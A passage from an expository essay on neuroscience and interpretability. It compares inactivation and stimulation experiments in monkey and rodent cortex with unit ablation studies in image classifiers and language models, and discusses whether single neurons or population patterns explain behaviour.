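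In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced each with muscimol, a drug that stops cells near the injection from firing but spares fibres passing through. They confirmed with nearby electrodes that the cells had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
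| Loss of sensitivity to motion when silenced | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |

LIP cells followed the monkeys' choices more closely than MT cells did, but the monkeys could do the motion task without LIP. After the injections in MT, performance recovered when the experimenters moved the motion out of the part of the visual field affected by the drug, so the monkeys were not just drowsy. The injections in LIP did affect a different task, in which the monkeys chose freely between two targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often.

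Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the drug had missed many of the relevant cells and that other areas had quickly taken over. They silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys and analysed the trials in order. During the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In the sessions with a clear bias, they were at first right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80% to 100% when the other was. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

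This undermines the conclusion that LIP plays no part in such decisions, since an area can contribute to a task without being essential to it. But it does not show that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing LIP mainly produced a bias against one side, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity. Neglect of that side of space could also cause such a bias. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that weaker evidence signals in one hemisphere would mainly produce a bias too, because LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both choices. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

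Compensation also occurs when MT is suppressed or damaged. In an experiment cited by Jeurissen and colleagues, monkeys compensated within a single trial when light suppressed their MT cells. Recovery from damage took longer. After Newsome and colleagues destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin, monkeys needed 3 to 8 times as many dots moving together, but they were back to normal within a week. A complete lesion of MT on one side left a smaller but permanent deficit. Impairments can also exaggerate an area's role, because suddenly silencing it may disturb other areas that would work well without it once they had adjusted.

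### The same signals in different formats

If almost every area contains almost every signal, finding a signal in an area is weak evidence of what that area does. How the population arranges its signals may be a better guide. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, a preprint by Ruff and colleagues, monkeys made decisions that depended on both the motion they saw and the reward on offer. Both MT and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex represented motion and reward. The MT population represented them separably, so a readout could recover either one without interference from the other. The prefrontal population represented them jointly, in a way that reflected how the monkeys combined them in their decisions.

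The researchers trained a recurrent neural network whose activity had the same two formats, and it predicted that stimulation would have different effects in the two areas. The monkeys' choices matched the prediction. If the dots moved to the right and the stimulated cells preferred upward motion, stimulating MT would bias the choice toward a direction in between. When the prefrontal cortex was stimulated, the monkeys chose either the direction of the dots or the direction the stimulated cells preferred, never one in between.

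We could not have predicted this difference from a list of what each cell responds to, since both areas contain cells that respond to motion. The arrangement of the cells may contribute as well as format. Neighbouring cells in MT share a preferred direction, so a current there adds a consistent signal. If cells in the prefrontal cortex are less neatly arranged, the same current would add a less consistent signal there.

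### When a few cells are enough

All these experiments changed many cells at once, but in rodents a single cortical cell can sometimes affect behaviour. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to lick when they felt a weak current in the part of cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They mixed in trials where they made only one cell fire. On average this produced a response on 5% of trials, but the effect varied widely between cells. Cells that appeared to be inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones.

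Five percent is a large effect for one cell among millions. If each cell had this effect independently, 14 cells firing together would produce a response on about half of trials. In 2020 Henry Dalgleish, Michael Häusser and colleagues used light to stimulate chosen cells in the same part of cortex in mice, and found that activating about 14 excitatory cells was enough for the mice to notice. Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues had reported in 2019 that stimulating as few as two well-chosen cells in mouse visual cortex could activate a larger group and change how mice performed a visual task.

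How much a single cell affects behavior depends greatly on which cell it is. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one very sensitive cell could help a rat detect a touch to its whiskers. They concluded that the readout gives extra weight to inhibitory cells and to cells in the deep layers that respond strongly to touch. Tuning is a useful guide to influence here, since the cells that responded most to the whiskers also affected detection most. But Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) found no detectable effect from single cells in the thalamus, which relays the whisker signals to the cortex and has far fewer cells. If having fewer cells were enough to give each one more influence, the effect there should have been larger.

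The rats also reported only that something had happened. A lick does not show whether the rat felt a touch, let alone the touch that the cell preferred. The experiments show that a single cell can influence behaviour, but they reveal little about what its spikes mean to the animal.

### Removing units from networks

In an artificial network, a researcher can remove one unit, leave everything else unchanged and test the network on the same inputs. In 2018 Ari Morcos, David Barrett and colleagues did this in image classifiers by setting units' outputs to zero. They measured each unit's class selectivity as (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its average activity for the class of image that drives it most and *b* is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. On average, removing highly selective units reduced accuracy no more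 than removing unselective ones. Networks that had memorized images with random labels depended more on single units than networks that had learned real categories.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. When they removed a single unit, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on a few particular classes fell substantially, and the unit's selectivity predicted these losses well. If removing a unit cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% on only one of 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by just 0.04 percentage points. Both groups agreed that selectivity does not predict the effect on overall accuracy, so they disagreed largely about whether to judge a unit's importance by overall accuracy or by accuracy on particular classes.

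Matthew Leavitt and Morcos then changed selectivity during training. In 2020 they reported that discouraging selectivity improved one network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and that in another they could cut it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Encouraging selectivity made networks worse. Networks can therefore classify images without selective units, but this does not show whether the selective units in an ordinary network contribute to its performance.

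A unit in an artificial network can be removed exactly, but the result isn't always easy to interpret. Suppose a unit's output is 5 for every input. It carries no information, but setting it to zero changes the sum in every unit that receives it, and the network may fail because such values never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average avoids this. In an extreme case, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single weight from a language model could leave it unable to produce sensible text. The weight helps create a very large activity at the start of the text. This activity appears whatever the text is about, so its tuning curve for meaning would be flat.

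Language models can also compensate for damage without further training. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, a later layer often changed its output to make up for part of the loss. If removing a component has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing, as it was in LIP.

More recent work on language models has tested groups of units and directions. Badr AlKhamissi, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) applied neuroscientists' test for finding the brain's language areas to 18 language models. They ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Removing the top 1% damaged language performance far more than removing the same number of units at random. Tuning did predict function here, but for a group of units and a very broad contrast.

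Directions need causal tests just as single units do, and they can pass or fail them. Removing the directions that represented the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku disrupted its line breaks, but moving the activity partway round the ring of weekdays in Llama hardly changed its answers.

### The neuron or the population

There is still a good physical argument for Horace Barlow's view that each active cell has a fairly specific meaning. Spikes travel along the output fibres of particular neurons to particular synapses. Because a direction in activity space has no fibre of its own, it affects another cell only if that cell's synapses have the right weights. Anatomy can also pick out cells with a common role, as in the rats whose cells projecting to the striatum all represented the value of a choice. A population account that ignores these connections may describe patterns that no cell uses.

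The best argument for focusing on the population is that what an animal or a network can do often depends on a joint pattern of activity that no single cell has. Whether a linear readout can apply a rule to new conditions depends on the geometry of the whole population's response. This geometry can stay the same while single cells change their tuning, as happens between English and Spanish. Anne Churchland, whose group helped record the mouse cortex data, also makes an argument from development. She told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because its fibres don't have to reach precise targets.

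A 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that joint patterns constrain behaviour. Monkeys controlled a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex, which varied mostly along about ten dimensions. The experimenters then changed the decoder that turned this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys usually learned to use a new decoder within hours if it relied on patterns within those dimensions, but mostly failed if it required patterns outside them. Judging by the tuning of individual cells, those outside patterns would not have looked harder to produce.

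These arguments conflict only if the same unit must explain every part of the brain. A single cell explains the most where later cells depend heavily on it. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* gives an example from rats. In the facial nucleus, whose cells drive the muscles, each spike causes a brief twitch, usually of one whisker, after a fixed delay. A spike in the motor cortex also affects the whiskers, but more slowly, and the direction and timing of the movement depend on the other spikes in the sequence.
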